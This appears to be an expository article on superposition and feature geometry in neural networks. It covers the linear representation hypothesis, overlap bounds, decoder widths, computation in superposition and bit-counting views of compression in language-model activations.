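# Superposition and feature geometry: are neural representations compressed, and how is structure tested that no picture can show?

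## Background: activations as points, features as directions

In an artificial neural network, superposition means storing many properties of an input along overlapping directions in a shared space of numbers. The superposition hypothesis says that trained networks do this on a large scale, and so represent more properties than their internal space has dimensions. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, used the hypothesis to explain why single units inside a network often respond to several unrelated things. Much of the current work on finding concepts inside language models assumes the hypothesis is true.

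### Activation vectors and neurons

A network computes in layers. A typical layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), adds a constant to each result and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function. One common function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output list is the layer's activation vector for that input. If the vector has m numbers, the layer has width m, and the vector is a point in m-dimensional space. Each neuron is one of the point's coordinates.

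Most large language models are transformers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a transformer as a map from a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) to a sequence of vectors, one for each position in the text, and from those vectors to predictions of the next token. Each position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

Suppose a layer of width m = 4,096 has to store d = 1,000,000 properties, of which k = 50 are active on any one input. These are round figures for illustration and don't come from an actual model.

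### Features and the linear representation hypothesis

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French" or "this text mentions a dog". Researchers don't agree on an exact definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three and tentatively uses one that defines a feature, roughly, as a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) uses the word more loosely, for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure in a network's activations or manipulate by changing them.

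The choice of feature can decide the result of an experiment. Lee and colleagues describe how researchers fitted linear probes to the activations of OthelloGPT, a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, tuned to predict some property. Probes trained to classify stones as black or white were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while those trained to classify them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99 per cent. Someone who had tested only for colour might have concluded that the network did not store the board in any simple way.

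What made the second set of probes succeed is the pattern that the linear representation hypothesis describes. According to the hypothesis, an activation vector h is approximately a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

with one term for each of the d features. Here f₁ is the value of the first feature on this input and w₁ is its direction, a fixed vector of m numbers.

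In a layer with two neurons, the feature "French" might have the direction (1, 0) and "dog" the direction (0, 1). A French text with many mentions of dogs might have the value 1 for "French" and 2 for "dog". Its activation vector is then 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (1, 2). We can read a feature back by taking the inner product of the activation vector and the feature's direction, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. For "dog", this gives 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, the original value. Only the step from features to activation vector has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues point out that the features themselves are almost certainly complicated nonlinear functions of the text.

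The idea has roots in the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart argued that every neuron in a network helps to encode many concepts. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, contrasts this "distributed" view with the "local" one, in which each neuron represents its own concept. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found regularities in the vectors that language models assign to words. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding that for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", which looked like evidence of a direction for gender. Such regularities were less widespread than this example suggests. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75 per cent of such analogies on one test and fewer than 30 per cent on a larger one. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the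 AI company Anthropic, combined these ideas with compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a mostly-zero signal from few measurements, and showed superposition arising in small networks with known features. Their paper also popularised the name of the linear hypothesis, which Lee and colleagues counted in two new papers in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

As the hypothesis became popular, people disagreed over what it claims. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the original wording had conflated two ideas: that each feature is a single direction, and that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He thought the second idea was much deeper, and it allows for features that need several dimensions. The standard example is the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally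 Linear* (2024) that language models arrange the days in a circle, which a single direction cannot represent.

Whether such a circle refutes the hypothesis therefore depends on the version. Lee and colleagues list it as a counterexample to the strong version, in which every feature is a direction. On Olah's reading, it is not a counterexample as long as it adds to other features and scales in the ordinary way. Lee and colleagues also list a harder case for Olah's reading, in which a recurrent network (an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time) stores a token's position in concentric shells. Distance from the centre encodes the position, so scaling the vector changes its meaning.

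*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a strong version of the claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but grants that directions approximate some features well. The weak version is that some features are directions, and Lee and colleagues object that hardly any finding could count against it. They propose stating each claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs, and specifying whether the claim is that a probe can read the feature or that the network uses it. The Othello probes show only that the features can be read.

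### Superposition: overlap and recovery

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, proposed a definition with two conditions, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt. A set of features is in superposition if

1. the direction of every feature in the set overlaps with that of at least one other, meaning that the two are not at right angles (their inner product is not zero), and
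2. a single decoder recovers every feature in the set to a stated tolerance.

Levine gives a two-dimensional example of overlap. Five features lie in a plane, each with a direction of length 1 that points to a corner of a regular pentagon, so neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. Feature 1 is read by taking the inner product of the activation with its direction. When only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the reading is exactly 1. If its neighbour, feature 2, is also active with value 1, the reading is 1.31, and the extra 0.31 is interference from feature 2. If the second active feature is instead two corners away, at 144 degrees, the reading is 0.19, and feature 1 could easily be missed. The hypothesis therefore depends on sparsity, the condition that few features are active at once.

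The recovery condition excludes directions from which no decoder can recover the feature values. A decoder here is any procedure that takes the activation vector and returns an estimate of each feature. Shi and colleagues score the decoder on each feature with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the feature's variance. Perfect recovery scores 1, and always guessing the feature's average scores 0. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, every feature in the set must score at least 0.95. Because the score averages over inputs, a decoder may meet this threshold and still fail badly on rare inputs.

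Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest possible case, two features in a layer one number wide. Each feature is present (1) with probability p and absent (0) otherwise, independently of the other. The network stores the difference, h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder outputs feature 1 when h is positive and feature 2 when h is negative. It is wrong only when both features are present, because h is then 0, the same as when neither is present. If p is 1 in 100, that happens on one input in 10,000, and each feature scores about 0.99. If the decoder can only compute weighted sums, however, the score cannot exceed 0.5, no matter how rare the features are.

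So a linear probe can do poorly on a feature that the network stores and that another decoder reads almost perfectly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg et al., 2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that networks represent features linearly and that a linear decoder can read them. Only the first is true in the example with one number.

Neither condition requires a particular number of features. Two directions 60 degrees apart in a plane satisfy both, because we can solve exactly for the two values. Elhage and colleagues used "superposition" more narrowly, for cases with more features than dimensions. Both usages can apply when a layer has more features than dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, so with a million features some must overlap. This overlap does not guarantee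 that a decoder can recover all the features.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. This can happen without superposition, although people often treat the two as the same phenomenon. Shi and colleagues show the difference by starting with two features that lie along the neuron axes, as "French" and "dog" did above, and rotating both directions by 45 degrees. If the rotation is clockwise, "French" becomes (0.71, −0.71) and "dog" becomes (0.71, 0.71). The earlier text, with values 1 and 2, now has the activation vector (2.12, 0.71) instead of (1, 2). Each neuron now depends on both features, so anyone looking at one neuron at a time would call both polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the two directions are still at right angles and don't overlap. Reading them by inner product still returns exactly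 1 and 2.

Elhage and colleagues say that features often fail to line up with the neuron axes, even though real networks have a reason to keep them there, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Sometimes the computation itself calls for a mixture of features. For example, a network can compute the product xy as ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², with some neurons that respond to the sum and others that respond to the difference. Each of those neurons responds to both x and y, even though there are only two quantities to store and enough room for both.

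Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons, as in word vectors, where the directions for different words or meanings can overlap. No nonlinear function acts on the separate coordinates of a word vector, so nothing distinguishes them from other directions, and Elhage and colleagues do not call them neurons.

The rotation argument requires angles to stay fixed, but some changes of coordinates alter them. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that rotations and uniform scaling preserve angles, while a general invertible linear map does not. For example, a map that keeps (1, 0) fixed and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1) turns two perpendicular directions into directions 45 degrees apart. If the next set of weights undoes the change, the network still computes the same function. Yao and colleagues show that a transformer's attention layers,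 which mix information between positions, allow this freedom in the query and key vectors they compare, so we can't infer anything about the function the network computes from an angle measured there.

A claim that features overlap should therefore include where in the network the overlap was measured. But when a space of m dimensions contains more than m feature directions, no invertible change of coordinates can put them all at right angles to each other.

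### Three claims in one phrase

People often summarize this by saying that networks hold information "compressed beyond visualizable dimensions". The phrase combines three claims, and any one of them can be true while the other two are false.

The activation space of any layer with more than three neurons has too many dimensions to draw, but we can infer very little about its structure from that. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, each neuron could represent a different feature, with no overlap between features. If the activations all lay in a single plane, a flat picture would show all of their structure.

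According to the superposition hypothesis, a network's activation space holds more features than it has dimensions. Five feature directions can fit in a plane if they point to the corners of a pentagon, and Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that put five features into two dimensions. The claim is much harder to check in a large trained model because researchers don't know the features beforehand. They have to estimate the directions, for instance with sparse autoencoders, which learn a long list of directions and reconstruct each activation from a few of them.

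*The features form shapes that a picture in two or three dimensions would miss.* This can happen even in a small, uncrowded space. A helix in three-dimensional space looks like a circle when viewed along its axis, because that view hides all movement along the axis. Similarly, a network might represent the day of the week on a circle in two dimensions and the month on a circle in two others. Together, the four dimensions represent every combination of day and month, but a plot of the first two shows only a ring of seven points, with all twelve months overlapping at each point.

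Such plots usually show the first few principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. In Anthropic's 2024 notes, Olah warned against treating a clean shape in those components as the whole structure. What looks like leftover noise may be essential to the geometry, because the network may need to keep nearby points further apart than the simple shape allows. The number of features also doesn't determine how they are arranged. In the usual account of superposition, networks spread directions out to keep interference low. Prieto and colleagues point out that this account does not explain the rings of months and the clusters of related features that researchers have found in real language models, and they attribute both to features that tend to occur together.

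## Mathematical results: how many directions fit, and which features can be read back

A layer of width 4,096 can fit far more than 4,096 directions if they only have to be nearly perpendicular, and the superposition hypothesis relies on this fact. But even if a million directions fit, it may be impossible to read back the features stored along them.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

We can choose a random direction in m dimensions by flipping a coin for each coordinate, writing 1/√m for heads and −1/√m for tails. The resulting vector has length 1, so the inner product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is a sum of m terms, each equal to 1/m where the two coins agree and −1/m where they differ. Agreements and disagreements mostly cancel, so the sum averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√m. At m = 4,096 this is 1/64, or about 0.016, which puts a typical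 pair within one degree of perpendicular.

A million directions make about half a trillion pairs, and some of those pairs will have cosines far from the typical value. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, limits how likely large deviations are. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* uses it to show that a given pair has a cosine outside ±μ with probability at most 2exp(−mμ²/2). Multiplying by the number of pairs shows that the chance of any pair among d directions falling outside that range is at most d²exp(−mμ²/2). In the running example, this bound is 1 in 100 when μ is about 0.126. So with at least 99 per cent probability, every pair among a million random directions meets at an angle between about 83 and 97 degrees.

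The number of directions grows exponentially with the width m because m is in the exponent. Doubling the width to 8,192 at the same limit of 0.126 raises the number the formula allows from a million to ten trillion. The limit μ is also in the exponent, and it is squared, so a stricter limit greatly reduces the number. At width 4,096 with a limit of 0.05, the formula guarantees only one direction, even though the coordinate axes alone supply 4,096. The claim that exponentially many directions fit therefore holds for a fixed limit once the width is large enough.

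The *Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, from 1984, is a more general result of this kind. For any N points and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, there is a linear map into m dimensions, with m of order (log N)/ε², that changes the squared distance between any two of the points by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The required m doesn't depend on the dimension of the original space.

We can get from distances to angles by applying the lemma to the origin and the tips of d perpendicular vectors of length 1. After the map, their squared lengths are within ε of 1 and their squared distances from one another are within 2ε of 2, so their inner products are at most 2ε in size. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that d directions whose pairwise cosines are at most μ in size need a width of at least order log d/(μ² log(1/μ)), so one can't do much better than the lemma.

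The lemma concerns points chosen in advance, which here are the individual directions. An activation vector is a sum of many directions, and two different combinations can add up to the same vector even when every pair of directions is well separated.

### The least possible overlap

Carefully arranging the directions can't reduce their average overlap much below that of random directions. This limit follows from the *Gram matrix*, the d-by-d table of inner products between all d directions. If every direction has length 1, the d diagonal entries are all 1. The matrix has no negative eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its own axes), and at most m of them are nonzero because the directions lie in m dimensions.

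The eigenvalues add up to the diagonal total, d, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries in the table. If m numbers have a fixed total of d, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal to d/m, and it is then d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal gives

total squared overlap ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m

where each pair counts twice. For the pentagon, with five directions in two dimensions, the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. We can check this directly. Each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with squared cosine 0.095, and two others at 144 degrees, with squared cosine 0.655. These add up to 1.5 for each direction and 7.5 for all five, so the pentagon has the least total overlap possible.

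There are d(d − 1) ordered pairs, and the largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average one. This gives the *Welch bound*:

largest overlap ≥ √((d − m)/(m(d − 1)))

For five directions in a plane, the Welch bound is 0.61, but the pentagon's largest overlap is 0.81. The pentagon minimizes the total squared overlap but doesn't spread it evenly across pairs. Three directions 120 degrees apart minimize the total and spread it evenly, since every pair has a cosine of −0.5 and the bound is 0.5. Mathematicians call an arrangement that meets the Welch bound an *equiangular tight frame*.

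In the running example, the Welch bound is 0.0156, almost the same as the typical overlap of random directions. The expected total squared overlap for random directions is only 0.4 per cent above the minimum. Careful placement therefore cannot make a network's million directions noticeably more perpendicular on average, but it can avoid the worst pairs or put the larger overlaps between features that rarely occur together.

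### When the features cannot be read back

Shi and colleagues use the three directions at 120 degrees, which are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, to show what this spacing does and doesn't guarantee. Suppose the features can't be negative, and the decoder takes the inner product of the activation with each direction and then applies a ReLU. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, which recovers all three features exactly. The same holds for any other value, so the plane stores three features perfectly as long as only one is active at a time.

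If all three are active with equal values, the directions cancel and the activation is zero. The activation is also zero when nothing is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with colours, using the three directions for red, green and blue. Adding equal amounts of all three doesn't change the position, so a dark red with one third red and no green or blue has the same position as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If we allow at most two of the three at once, every position corresponds to only one colour, but the plane can no longer represent salmon or white.

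In these examples the activation itself has lost the information. In other cases it is still there, and a weighted sum fails to get it out. The simplest is the earlier example of two features in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature there is present with probability p, and the decoder, which applies a ReLU to h and to −h, errs only when both are. The average squared error on each feature is therefore p², and the variance is p(1 − p), which gives

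R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best R² a linear decoder can reach stays at ½, because it equals the squared correlation between the feature and h, and each feature supplies half of the variance in h. Prieto and colleagues call it *linear superposition* when a linear decoder can recover a feature to the stated tolerance, and *non-linear superposition* when only a non-linear decoder can.

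Storing both features in one number still gives a lower error than storing only one of them whenever p is below ½. A layer that stored only feature 1 and always output 0 for feature 2 would have a total squared error of p, while sharing the number and using the ReLU decoder gives 2p².

The limit of ½ is a special case of a general result. A linear decoder can recover at most m independent combinations of the features. Shi and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, any linear decoder leaves at least a fraction (d − m)/d of the total variance unexplained. The average R² is therefore at most m/d, which is 0.4 per cent in the running example. The average can be higher for correlated features, because they vary in fewer independent ways.

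A linear probe can detect a rare feature well even when its R² is very low. R² compares the probe's squared error with the variance of the feature, and a feature present on 50 inputs in a million has a variance of only about 0.00005. Suppose a probe reads about 1 when the feature is present and about 0 otherwise, with a typical error of 0.1. Its mean squared error is about 0.01, which is 200 times the variance, so its R² is about −199. A threshold at one half would still detect the feature almost perfectly. Results about linear decoding can therefore seem to contradict each other when one uses R² and another uses the largest absolute error.

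### How wide a layer each decoder needs

Results on the necessary width usually concern the second kind of error. They also assume that at most k features are active at once, but not necessarily anything about which ones.

The results that need the least width come from compressed sensing. Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others showed in the mid-2000s that a width of order k log(d/k) is enough to recover every combination of k active features out of d exactly. One suitable decoder is *basis pursuit*. From all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activation, it chooses the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. The decoder is nonlinear and has to solve a new optimization problem for each input.

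Basis pursuit needs a stronger condition than small overlap between pairs. The *restricted isometry property* requires that any combination of a few directions has roughly the length it would have if those directions were perpendicular, so small groups of directions can't cancel out the way the three directions in the plane did. The condition has to hold for groups of 2k directions, because if two different combinations of k features gave the same activation, their difference would be a combination of up to 2k features that gave zero. Random directions satisfy the property with high probability at the width above.

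Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, points out that a width of order k is enough if one stores the k largest values and their index numbers. But a slight error in an index number would recover the wrong feature, whereas the values recovered from a sum of directions change only slightly when the sum is slightly off. Numbers of unlimited precision can also hold unlimited information, so such schemes raise the question of how many bits a dimension holds.

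A linear decoder uses one fixed set of weights for all inputs, so it can't search for the active features, and it needs a wider layer to work on every combination. An exact result that Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove for equiangular tight frames shows why the extra width is needed. In one such frame, 50 directions fit in 25 dimensions, with every pair at a cosine of either 1/7 or −1/7. Each feature is present (1) or absent (0), and the decoder takes the activation's inner product with each direction and compares it with a threshold.

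Suppose k features are present. An absent feature's reading can be as high as k/7, if all its overlaps with the present features are positive. A present feature's reading can be as low as 1 − (k − 1)/7, if all its overlaps with the others are negative. With k = 3 these limits are 3/7 and 5/7, and a threshold between them works for every set of features. With k = 4 both limits are 4/7, so a feature can give the same reading when it is absent as when it is present. Three is therefore the largest k for which the decoder works on every set, but it also works on many larger sets. The paper shows a set of six features in this space that the decoder identifies without error, using a threshold of 6/7.

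When d is much larger than m, the worst-case limit for these frames is about half the square root of m. For the running example of a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the exact formula gives 32. This decoder would therefore fail on some sets of 50, even if those directions could form an equiangular tight frame.

The worst case needs more width than the typical case because of how interference adds up. Each active feature contributes interference of about 1/√m, with either sign. If all k contributions have the same sign, they add up to k/√m, and keeping that below a fixed tolerance requires a width m of order k². If the signs are random, most of the interference cancels and the total is typically √(k/m), so a width of order k is enough. Both widths also include a factor of log d, because the decoder has to keep interference low for all d features at once.

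*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves upper and lower bounds on the width needed in the worst case. A width of order k² log d is sufficient, because random directions then have cosines below ε/k, and k of those add up to less than ε. The lower bound is harder to prove, since the decoder may read a feature with a probe that points in a different direction from the one that stores it. If the layer is too narrow, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes, meaning that the probe for one responds noticeably to the other. A theorem about graphs then shows that so many pairs interfere that some probe responds noticeably to at least 2k wrong features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so an input that activates k of the corresponding features makes the probe's error too large.

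The table gives the orders of width for the running example. It omits constants, uses natural logarithms and rounds the results.

| Decoder | Inputs it has to handle | Order of the width | With d = 1,000,000 and k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimization, such as basis pursuit | Every set of k features | k log(d/k) is enough | 500 |
| One linear map | Every set of k features | k² log d is enough | 35,000 |
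| One linear map | Every set of k features | (k²/log k) log(d/k) is necessary | 6,300 |
| One linear map | A typical set of k, with random directions | k log d is enough | 700 |

A width of 4,096 lies between the first two rows. It seems ample for sparse optimization and far too small for a linear map that has to handle every input. But the constants can be large. If the linear map only has to keep errors below one half, so that a threshold can tell whether a feature is present, the explicit version of the random construction needs a width of about 550,000. That is more than half the number of features, so there would be little compression. A better construction might need a smaller width, and the constant in the lower bound isn't known well enough to rule that out.

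The typical case is more favourable. At width 4,096, the interference from 50 features of value 1 has a standard deviation of √(50/4,096), or about 0.11. If the decoder uses a threshold of 0.6, a normal approximation predicts roughly 0.03 false alarms and 0.006 misses per input, so the decoder would identify all 50 features, with no false alarms among the other 999,950, on about 97 per cent of inputs. The guarantee that Vompa proves is more conservative, requiring a width of about 7,600 to keep errors below one half on 99 per cent of inputs with no other noise. In his simulations of layers with up to 512 dimensions and up to 4,096 features, with 40,000 trials for each setting, the normal approximation came close to the actual failure rate when failures were rare.

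Adding a ReLU doesn't remove the worst-case limit. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if its output is positive exactly when a feature is present, the weighted sum going into it must be higher for every input with the feature than for any input without it. In the example with one number, the ReLU reduced the average error, but the decoder still failed when both features were present. For features that are either present or absent, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that the lower bound applies with or without a ReLU, provided k is below √d. The running example meets that condition, since 50 is well below 1,000. The version for graded values is less useful here, because its proof would need the tolerance to be above 0.79.

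Standard sparse autoencoders also read an activation with one linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function. Vompa therefore suggests that language models could store features more densely than these autoencoders can read. Transformers can make the repeated corrections that a stronger decoder needs, but this doesn't show that trained ones do.

### Which guarantee applies to a real network

The typical-case result assumes that the directions are random and that the set of features is chosen without regard to them. In a trained network, both come from the same data, so the result may not apply, even though the network doesn't have to work on every conceivable input. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions, so that each helps the decoder read the other. The network's directions might then be badly suited to reading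 the combination in "Christmas in July". If unusual combinations matter, as they do for reasoning about new situations, the worst case can't be dismissed.

Features that can be read separately must have nearly perpendicular directions if each feature's storage direction and probe both have length close to 1. Without that restriction, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* constructs an exception by adding the same long vector to every direction in a nearly perpendicular set. With an added vector of length 3, any two features have a cosine of about 0.9. The probes are the original directions plus a different long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first one. Each probe still reads its own feature and hardly responds to the others, although it is almost perpendicular to the direction that stores the feature. The width is of the same order as before, with a larger constant. So high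 cosines between feature directions don't show that the features are hard to read, because interference comes from the overlap between one feature's probe and another feature's storage direction.

All of the width results also assume that the decoder already has the right directions, but researchers have to estimate a language model's directions from its activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) asks whether only one set of directions is possible if each activation is a sum of a few directions from a well-behaved dictionary. It explains its theorem by comparing the directions to words. If a dictionary describes every situation in a few words, then any dictionary with even one word fewer must use twice as many words for some situation. Researchers would thus be able to recognize the smaller dictionary by its longer descriptions. This helps only if the activations really are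 sums of a few directions from such a dictionary.

### Storing features and computing new ones

So far the layer has only had to preserve features, but a network also has to compute new features from them. The next layer can't start by reading out every existing feature separately. If it has 4,096 neurons, it computes only 4,096 weighted sums, far too few to read a million features separately.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing takes much more room than storing. In their main example, the inputs are features that are present or absent, and each output is the AND of two of them, which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. A task is an ordered list of d′ such pairs. The same network architecture must be able to perform any such task, with weights chosen for that task.

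The lower bound comes from counting bits. Different tasks need different weights, so the weights must contain enough information to identify the task. Specifying the order of a million outputs takes about 18 million bits, slightly more than the 16.8 million that a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix holds at one bit per weight. In general, the weights need at least order d′ log d′ bits for d′ outputs. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of layers, the width must be at least of order √(d′ log d′). Allowing the network to make some mistakes doesn't change this order.

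The bound implies that a network of width m can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features. With constants omitted, this is about two million at m = 4,096, so it would not rule out the million features of the running example. But the limit grows slightly slower than the square of the width, while the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with width. *Compressed Computation* (2025) infers from this gap that models are likely under strong pressure to compute with as few neurons as possible.

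Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit. With a width of order √d′ log d′, it performs any of these tasks exactly when at most two inputs are active. When each input affects only a few outputs, the network sends it to overlapping groups of neurons assigned to those outputs and computes the ANDs there. The outputs are in superposition, like the inputs, so another network of the same kind can use them without errors building up. For k active inputs, the required size grows by a factor of order k2ᵏ log d. At k = 50, this factor is far too large to be practical, so the construction does little to explain how a network could compute in the running example.

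*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) seems to break the lower bound. It considers a layer that computes the AND of every pair of d features. Using one neuron per pair, each computing ReLU(x + y − 1) for features x and y, would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. In the paper's construction, each neuron instead connects to a random subset of the features and responds when at least two of them are present. To read the AND of a pair, one averages all the neurons connected to both features. Other features can also activate some of these neurons, but this happens rarely if few features are present at once, so the average stays close to the right answer.

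Their theorem requires a width of order √d for inputs in superposition, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on accuracy, though the paper's abstract gives d^(2/3), which is larger. With about d²/2 outputs, even d^(2/3) is below the lower bound that Adler and Shavit prove. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Computing *all* pairs is a single fixed task, so the network doesn't have to encode which pairs to compute or in what order. Someone who wants a particular AND supplies that information in the weights used to read it.

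The savings are also smaller at realistic sizes than the formulas suggest. When each input feature has its own neuron, the theorem requires a width that grows only as the eighth power of log d. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features this power alone is about 25 billion. Using one neuron per pair would take 500 billion, so the construction does save neurons, but both figures are far larger than the width of a real layer.

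Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights makes the same ANDs readable. A probe may therefore find the AND of two features in a trained network even if training did nothing to produce it. They also show that features can be readable but of little use to the next layer. Two features may each be separable by a threshold, but with so small a margin that no single further layer can make their AND separable. To compute over many layers, the network has to keep the errors in its features small, and their construction inserts extra layers between steps to reduce these errors.

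Adler and Shavit argue that the lower bound also limits how far a model can be shrunk by removing weights, storing them with fewer bits or training a smaller model to imitate it. A model that must still be able to perform any task in such a family needs enough bits in its weights to specify the task. But a trained language model performs one particular collection of computations, and the bound does not rule out a much smaller network that performs the same ones. Shi and colleagues point out that before applying the bound to such a model, one would have to show that its task meets the assumptions of the proof.

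## Information theory: compression in dimensions or in bits

The widths in the previous section are numbers of dimensions, whereas ordinary compression, such as zipping a file, reduces the number of bits. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions and still use only a small fraction of the bits it could hold, as the layer in the running example does.

### Counting the bits

There are about 3 × 10²³⁵ ways to choose 50 active features out of a million. Giving each choice its own label takes the base-2 logarithm of that number, about 782 bits. A list of 50 index numbers at 20 bits each would take more, 1,000 bits, because it also records an order that doesn't matter. Storing the strength of each active feature to 8 bits adds 400 bits to the label, for a total of 1,182.

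The layer's 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, hold 65,536 bits. Although there are 244 features for every dimension, recording which ones are present takes less than 2 per cent of those bits because the features are sparse. If every feature were present half the time, independently of the others, recording them all would take a million bits, about 15 times what the layer has. Shi and colleagues point out that rearranging the feature directions does not change how many states a layer can distinguish, so superposition does not increase its capacity in bits.

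*Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to replace each 512-number vector that the agents exchange with 16 entries from a dictionary of 4,096 directions. Each entry needs a 12-bit index and a 32-bit strength, so the code takes 704 bits, compared with 16,384 bits for the original vector at 32 bits per number. The code reproduces the vector only approximately.

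Most of the 65,536 bits may not be usable. Suppose each number lies between −R and R, and later layers can distinguish two values only if they differ by at least δ. Shi and colleagues then count at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ distinguishable activations. With 16 distinguishable levels per number, the capacity falls to 16,384 bits.

Rounding errors and parts of the activation unrelated to the features also act as noise. For Gaussian noise, Claude Shannon's capacity formula gives ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits per number, where S/N is the signal's variance divided by the noise's variance. Even if the noise has twice the variance of the signal, the layer can carry about 1,198 bits, slightly more than the 1,182 in the example. But this limit assumes the best possible code and an unrestricted decoder, and simple decoders need more room.

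### Why the storage is still lossy

A representation can lose information even when it has bits to spare. In the earlier example, where two features are stored in one number, h = f₁ − f₂, a value of 0 can mean that both features are present or that neither is. If each is present on one input in 100, the pair carries an average of 0.1616 bits of information per input, and h retains 0.1601 of them.

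A single number could store both features exactly, so the loss isn't caused by a shortage of bits. For example, h = f₁ + 2f₂ takes a different value, from 0 to 3, for each of the four combinations. The difficulty is in reading the features back from h. Feature 1 is present when h is 1 or 3 and absent when h is 0 or 2, so no single threshold on h can detect it. The lossy version needs only one ReLU for each feature.

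In the running example, the threshold decoder from the previous section fails on about 3 per cent of typical inputs. The activation may still determine all 50 features on those inputs, in which case a stronger decoder could recover them.

*Rate-distortion theory*, which Shannon developed in 1959, gives the lowest possible rate (the number of bits a code uses) for each permitted distortion (the average error after decoding). Storing whether a feature is present, when it occurs on one input in 100, takes 0.081 bits per input if every answer must be right. If one answer in 1,000 may be wrong, 0.069 bits are enough. If one in 100 may be wrong, the code needs no bits, because the decoder can always output "absent". A network that only has to keep its average error low can similarly do well by ignoring rare features.

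*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the squared reconstruction error of small autoencoders like those of Elhage and colleagues. The bounds are tight when features are very sparse. They describe the distortion of a superposed code but do not give its rate in bits.

### Counting effective features

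Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, define superposition as compression beyond the lossless limit, and propose a way to measure it in trained networks. They fit a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a layer's activations. Researchers call the entries of an SAE's dictionary *latents*, to avoid assuming that they match the network's own features. For each latent, Bereska and colleagues add up its strength over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives its share pᵢ. They then compute

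H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F = e^H(p)

ψ = F/m

where H(p) is the Shannon entropy of the shares, F is the number of "effective features" and ψ is the number of effective features per neuron.

F equals n when n latents have equal shares, and is smaller when the shares are unequal. Suppose an SAE for a two-neuron layer has three latents with total strengths 8, 4 and 4. Their shares are ½, ¼ and ¼, so H is 1.04, F is 2.83 and ψ is 1.41. Bereska and colleagues would say the layer simulates 2.83 neurons with two, and they interpret any ψ above 1 as superposition.

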